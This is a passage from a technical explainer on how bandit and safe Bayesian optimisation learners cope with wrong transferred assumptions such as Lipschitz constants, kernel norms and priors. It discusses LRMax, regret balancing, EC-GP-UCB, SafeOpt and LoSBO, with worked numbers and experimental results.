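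The learner can't calculate the exact distance to an earlier task, because it doesn't yet know the new one. Where it has too little data, it assumes the largest difference any two tasks could have. With γ = 0.9, D could be as high as 19, so the old values may be of little use at first. Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore let the user supply a smaller limit, D_max, on how much tasks in the series can differ. If D_max is 0.1, an old value of 4 implies a new value of at most about 5, even before the learner explores. D_max has the same function as V in a bandit problem.

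The guarantee against negative transfer follows from two properties of the limits that LRMax uses. With high probability, they are never below the true optimal values, so LRMax doesn't reject a good action because of an old task. They are also never above the maximum that RMax would assume. The proven bound on the number of samples LRMax needs is therefore no worse than the one for RMax. The guarantee only compares worst-case bounds, so LRMax could still do worse than RMax in a particular run. The guarantee also depends on D_max. If the user sets it too low, a limit can fall below the true value of the best action, as happens when V is too low.

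The learner can also estimate D_max from the tasks it has explored. This works only after it has met the two tasks that differ most. If every possible task has a probability of at least p, the chance of having missed one of these two after m tasks is at most

2(1 − p)^m − (1 − 2p)^m.

Keeping this below 5% takes 17 tasks if p is 0.2 and 366 if p is 0.01. As with the shared subspaces in the previous section, rare tasks determine how long the learner must wait before relying on the structure.

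Lecarpentier and colleagues tested LRMax on an 11-by-11 grid. The learner started in the centre and earned a reward only in three cells near one corner. Tasks differed in the size of these rewards (0.8 to 1) and in the probability (up to 0.1) that the learner would slip and perform a different action. The researchers ran 10 series of 15 tasks, drawn from a set of five, and gave the learner 2,000 attempts of 10 steps each at every task.

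LRMax benefited from transfer starting with the second task. MaxQInit, the earlier method it was compared with, uses the highest value seen in any previous task as its limit. It needs enough tasks before that value is reliable, so it began to benefit only at task 12, but its limit was then tight enough to make further exploration unnecessary. A combination of the two methods did best.

Within a task, LRMax usually started well because it went straight to regions that had been good before. Its rewards then fell as it explored less promising regions, and rose again once it had ruled them out. A smaller D_max shortened this exploration. Some runs used a D_max of 0.1, although the reward in a single goal cell could differ by up to 0.2 between tasks, so this bound may have been too low. The experiments showed no negative transfer, but they were a mild test of a wrong bound, because the grid's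 rewards were all in the same corner and the good regions barely changed from task to task.

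## How can a learner limit the damage from a wrong transferred assumption?

A learner that takes a Lipschitz constant from earlier tasks can't be certain it holds for the new task. The learner can test the constant as rewards come in, keep an algorithm with a weaker assumption running as a fallback, or use an algorithm whose losses grow only gradually with the error in the constant. Each of these usually adds regret when the transferred assumption is correct.

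### Checking the constant during the task

The learner can put a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. If the intervals of two arms at distance d are more than L′·d apart, the learner can reject the assumed constant L′.

Suppose L′ is 1, two arms are 0.1 apart, and their averages differ by 0.3. The allowed difference is 0.1. If each interval extends by w on either side of its average, the gap between them is 0.3 − 2w, so w has to be below 0.1. Setting Hoeffding's bound on the probability of a miss after n plays, 2·exp(−2nw²), to 1% with w = 0.1 gives

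n = log(200)/(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 265

plays of each arm. The probability of rejecting a correct constant is then at most 2%.

Smaller violations take far longer to detect. If the averages differed by 0.15, the learner would need about 4,240 plays of each arm. A learner that repeats the check after every round also needs wider intervals, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, keeping the total probability of a false alarm below 1% raises the requirement from 265 to about 990 plays of each arm.

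A false alarm does little harm, because the learner goes back to exploring as if it had no structural assumption. It is more dangerous for a wrong constant to pass the check. A single pair of arms can refute L′, but pairs that satisfy it can't confirm it, because another pair may still violate it. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) estimate Lipschitz constants from a machine's archived operating data and treat every observed slope as an underestimate. Their method has to assume that the data cover the steepest region. One of their examples is the function 1.5·sin(x), which has its steepest slope, 1.5, at x = 0. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the slope between any two points is at most about 0.81, so data from that range could never refute a constant of 0.9.

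In a bandit problem, the assumed constant also affects which arms the learner plays. With L′ = 0.75 in task B, the learner settled on arm 5 without trying arm 4, the best arm. The steepest slope among the other four arms is 0.5, so L′ passes every check. Comparing arms 3 and 4 would show that L′ is too small after about 210 plays of each, but the learner has no reason to play arm 4. If it did, it would discover that arm 4 is better than arm 5 without needing the check. The check is therefore most useful when rewards from arms the learner plays anyway show that L′ is too small, so that it reconsiders arms it had ruled out.

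To test the constant everywhere, the learner would have to play every arm often, which can add more regret than the assumption saves. In the flat version of the six-arm problem, where a constant of 0.1 is correct, 265 plays of each of the five poor arms add about 132 to the regret. A learner that ignored structure would have a regret of only about 53 over the whole task. A rougher test with 21 plays of each arm adds only about 10, and it gives the learner a 99% chance of seeing at least one reward from an arm with a mean of 0.2. But it could easily miss an arm that gives rewards less often.

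### Running a fallback alongside

The learner can also run several base algorithms, each with a different assumption, and compare the rewards they earn. A selector, such as Corral or regret balancing, decides which algorithm chooses the next action. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) describes regret balancing in detail.

Each base algorithm i has a bound R_i(n) on the regret it should have after being used for n rounds, if its assumption is correct. The number of rounds it has been used so far is n_i. Each new round goes as follows.

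1. The selector picks the algorithm with the smallest R_i(n_i).
2. That algorithm chooses an action and updates its estimates with the reward.
3. For every algorithm, the selector adds R_i(n_i)/n_i and an allowance for noise to the average reward. If the algorithm's assumption is correct, the best arm's mean can't be higher than this.
4. The selector permanently drops an algorithm if this limit is below another algorithm's average reward, minus an allowance for noise.

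(The printed version of the last step compares total rewards, but the algorithms have had different numbers of rounds, so the comparison has to be per round.)

The first step keeps the bounds nearly equal, so the selector doesn't give many rounds to an algorithm with a high bound. With high probability, the selector never drops an algorithm whose bound is valid.

Suppose the learner in task B runs two algorithms. The first assumes L′ = 0.75 and has a regret bound of 2√n, and the second assumes no structure and has a regret bound of 4√n. The bounds are equal when the first algorithm has run for four times as many rounds as the second. If the first settles on arm 5 at once, it earns 0.60 per round. With the same 1% intervals as before, the selector drops it after about 7,000 rounds, even if the second has as much regret as its bound allows. By then, the learner has lost about 1,100 in reward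 because of the wrong assumption. Without the selector, the loss would have been 200,000 over a million rounds.

Suppose the structural assumption had been correct. Over a million rounds, the selector would give 800,000 to the first algorithm and 200,000 to the fallback. Each would have a bound of about 1,790, for a total of 3,580. Run alone for all million rounds, the first algorithm would have a bound of 2,000 and the fallback a bound of 4,000. Protecting against a wrong constant therefore loses nearly four-fifths of the improvement that a correct one would bring.

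A more sophisticated selector might do better, but none can match an oracle at every degree of smoothness. A selector and its base algorithms together form one algorithm that doesn't know the smoothness, so the impossibility theorem for adapting within a task applies to them too. Even Hadiji's MeDZO, which makes the best possible compromise, matches an oracle at only one degree of smoothness.

With finitely many arms, a selector whose fallback keeps regret logarithmic on every problem loses all the long-run advantage of knowing L, because the lower bound for problems without structure applies to it. It can still reduce regret over a limited number of rounds. The alternative is to give up the logarithmic guarantee and accept regret that grows like a power of T when the assumption fails.

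The fallback also has to make a meaningfully weaker assumption. If the two algorithms in task B assumed constants of 0.5 and 0.75, both could settle on arm 5. Their average rewards would then be the same, and the selector would have no basis for dropping either.

### Algorithms that tolerate small errors

Bogunovic and Krause also designed algorithms for assumptions that are only approximately true. The assumed class consists of the functions whose norm, under a given kernel, is at most B. They suppose that some function in this class is within ε of the true reward function at every action.

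The same measure works for a Lipschitz condition, where ε is half the largest amount by which the difference between any two arms' means exceeds the allowed limit. In task B, the means of arms 3 and 4 differ by 0.45, while a Lipschitz constant of 1.4 allows a difference of 0.42. Raising one mean and lowering the other by 0.015 would make the task satisfy the condition, so ε is 0.015. With a constant of L′ = 0.75, ε is about 0.11.

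If the learner knows ε, it can use EC-GP-UCB (Enlarged Confidence GP-UCB), which widens GP-UCB's confidence intervals from μ(x) ± ν·u(x) to μ(x) ± (ν + ε√t/σ)·u(x) in round t, where σ² is the noise variance used in the model. The extra width grows with t because more samples average out random noise but not a systematic error in the model. The regret over T rounds is at most of order

B√(γT) + γ√T + εT√γ.

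Here γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much T observations can reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. For the squared exponential kernel, γ grows only like a power of log T.

The first two terms are the regret with a correct kernel. With B = 1, γ = 10 and a million rounds, they total about 13,000, ignoring constants. The third term adds about 3,200 if ε is 0.001, 32,000 if it is 0.01 and 316,000 if it is 0.1. Regret grows linearly with the number of rounds in each case, but a small error adds little loss per round.

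In general, no algorithm can avoid linear regret here. Every such class contains a flat function, and the true function might be flat except at one action, where it is higher by ε. If there are infinitely many actions and nothing indicates which one is better, the learner loses ε in nearly every round.

This kind of guarantee does little to prevent the failure in the six-arm problem. Under an assumed constant of 0.1, arm 4 should be almost equal to its neighbours, but it exceeds them by 0.2, so ε is about 0.1. A bound of order εT then allows a loss of about 0.1 per round, which is what a learner stuck on arm 1 loses anyway. The guarantee is more useful when the model is slightly wrong in many places than when it is badly wrong in one.

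Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, is for a learner that doesn't know ε. It works in phases that double in length, starting with one round. Within a phase, it always plays the remaining action whose reward is most uncertain according to the kernel. At the end of each phase, it drops every action whose upper confidence limit is below the highest lower confidence limit, then discards the data and starts the next phase. Its regret is of the same order as EC-GP-UCB's, up to logarithmic factors.

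In the six-arm problem, an unlucky start made the learner neglect arm 4. That can't happen within a phase here, because the rewards don't affect which actions the learner tries until the phase ends. The algorithm may then drop the best action because the model is wrong, but it keeps one that is nearly as good.

Dropping actions this way requires the same actions to be available in every round. When the available actions change with a randomly drawn context, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB under regret balancing, each with a different ε. With a million rounds and γ = 10, they would use eight copies, with ε ranging from 0.32 down to 0.0025. Up to logarithmic factors, this adds only (B√γ + γ)² to the regret of a learner that knows ε, or about 170 if B is 1. Regret balancing adds so little here because it only has to match a learner whose regret already grows linearly.

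### When the learned prior is wrong

A wrong prior can do less harm than a constant that is too low, because a prior can describe which problems are likely without ruling any out. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, by Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), measures the harm from a wrong prior in Thompson sampling. A learner using Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the arms' mean rewards. In each round it draws one set of means from this distribution, plays the arm with the highest mean in that set, and updates the distribution with the reward.

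Let v be the total variation distance between the true prior and the learned one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If the means within a task never differ by more than b, using the wrong prior changes the expected reward over T rounds by at most

2·v·b·T².

One factor of T comes from the chance that the wrong prior changes the learner's choices at all, which is at most 2v per round and therefore at most 2vT over the task. The other comes from the size of the loss, because a learner whose choices have changed can lose up to b in each of the T rounds.

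With b = 1, v = 0.01 and ten rounds, the bound is 2, and the largest possible loss is 10. With 100 rounds, the bound is 200, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100. The bound is therefore useful only for short tasks or very accurate priors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can't be much tighter in general, because when there are many more arms than rounds, some pairs of nearby priors lead to rewards that differ by about a quarter of the bound.

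In a long task, new data can correct a wrong prior as long as the prior gives some probability to the true problem. A Lipschitz constant that is too low is like a prior that gives the true problem a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. A learner that is unsure of the constant could spread its probability over several values, including some high ones. This doesn't help much if the task is short, as when a news site can make only a few recommendations before a reader leaves.

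Learning an accurate prior can take millions of earlier tasks. With K arms and rewards of 0 or 1, Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of K²/v² tasks if the arms' means are independent. If the rewards and means are Gaussian and the means are correlated, it requires on the order of K⁴/v². Limiting the loss to 1 over ten rounds with b = 1 requires v to be 0.005, so with six arms the formulas give about 1.4 million and 52 million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

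Far fewer tasks were enough in their simulation, which had six arms in two correlated groups and ten rounds per task. After exploring for 5,000 tasks, a learner that estimated both the means and the correlations earned almost as much as one that knew the true prior. The earnings of a learner that estimated only the means levelled off well below that, so much of the benefit came from learning how the arms were related.

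### When some actions are forbidden

In the cases so far, a wrong assumption has only reduced the learner's reward. An engineer tuning a robot's controller also has to avoid settings that could make the robot crash, even once. Safe Bayesian optimisation deals with such problems. In the simplest version, the learner may try an action x only if its expected result f(x) is at least a known threshold h. It starts with one or more actions known to be safe and expands this set.

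SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe exploration, often uses a Lipschitz constant L to decide which untried actions are safe. It treats an untried action as safe if the lower confidence limit at some safe action, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least the safety threshold h. Suppose h is 0.5 and the lower limit at a tested action is 0.7. If the true constant is L = 2, the learner can safely move up to 0.1 away. If it wrongly assumes L′ = 1, it may move 0.2 away, where the true value could be as low as 0.3.

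If the assumed constant L′ is too low, the learner explores too little in an ordinary bandit problem but too boldly in one where it must avoid unsafe actions. The defences described above come too late in the second case, because the observation that refutes L′ may be the accident itself, and a selector would have to run an unsafe algorithm to learn that it is unsafe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the learner can't estimate L during the task either, because the samples it would need must already be safe. The assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as engineering knowledge, simulations or earlier tasks.

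SafeOpt relies on Gaussian process confidence intervals. The correct width of these intervals depends on an upper bound on the function's norm, but nobody knows how to derive this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, so many users extend the intervals two standard deviations on each side. To measure how often wrong assumptions lead to violations, Fiedler and colleagues tested several choices on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10. They ran each version 10,000 times per function, with 20 evaluations per run. They measured performance as the function's height above the threshold at the setting that looked best at the end, as a share of the greatest possible height.

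| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

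The versions with an assumed norm were designed to fail in at most 1% of runs. With a norm of 2.5, the failure rate averaged 0.86%, but on the worst function more than 13% of runs were unsafe. The guarantee is meant to hold for every function, and an engineer with a single machine can't rely on the average. Doubling the correct norm avoided violations, but the learner then couldn't get started in two-thirds of the runs.

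A wrong kernel also caused violations. With a length scale four times too long, they occurred in roughly one run in ten. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, although an average can't exceed the worst case.)

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose among actions that it already considers safe. To decide which actions are safe, it uses a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it accepts any action x′ for which

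y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If L and E are valid, f(x′) can't be below the left-hand side, so LoSBO never tries an unsafe action. A wrong kernel can slow it down but can't make it unsafe. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore enough to find the best safe action, although it performed best in this experiment.

LoSBO had no safety violations in the experiment, but it used a Lipschitz constant L calculated from the true function, with 10% added. The results therefore depend on a correct L and don't show how quickly violations would appear with a wrong one. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. A learner can also estimate L from earlier tasks, but it needs many of them to be safe. If the tasks are exchangeable and there are fewer than 99 earlier ones, the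 largest slope among them, with no margin added, has more than a 1% chance of being too low for the new task.

### Learning safe assumptions from earlier tasks

Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, choose the kernel's settings by testing them on data from earlier tasks. Too long a length scale or too small a variance makes the confidence intervals too narrow, so the learner may mistake unsafe actions for safe ones.

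For each candidate setting and each earlier task, the method fits a Gaussian process to the first n observations and predicts the rest with confidence intervals, repeating this for every possible n. The intervals are calibrated if, at each of 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, they contain at least that share of the remaining observations. Among the settings whose intervals are calibrated in every case, the method picks the one with the narrowest intervals on average.

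Testing every combination would take a long time, but the method can skip many of them because calibration almost always gets worse with a longer length scale and better with a larger variance. If one combination fails, the method can also rule out all those with a longer length scale and a smaller variance. For a precision of 1/32, it needs at most 243 tests, compared with 1,089 for a full grid.

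F-PACOH then uses the resulting Gaussian process as a cautious default, keeping its learned prior close to it where data are scarce. The learner does this separately for the objective and the safety constraint. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made safe optimisation faster without compromising safety.

The calibration test can miss a wrong assumption when the earlier data come from safe optimisation runs. Those runs avoided the region where the constraint fails, so they contain few observations of how sharply the function changes there. The method also assumes that the earlier tasks are representative of the new one.

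Other researchers try to estimate the norm itself. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate it from data, with statistical guarantees, and use the estimate to set the width of the confidence intervals. In their tests on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum, the resulting algorithm was safer and performed better than existing methods. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also addresses how to estimate the norm from samples. The difficulty is similar to that of estimating L. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues noted that the known general formulas for calculating the norm from function values give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

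Engineers have mostly not adopted these methods. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, most applications still use intervals of two or three standard deviations and fix the kernel's settings in advance, although it is often unclear how to choose those settings. The review cites one application in which wrong settings led to safety violations. It also calls finding a valid upper bound on L "not trivial", and suggests using simulations or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each setting affects the result.
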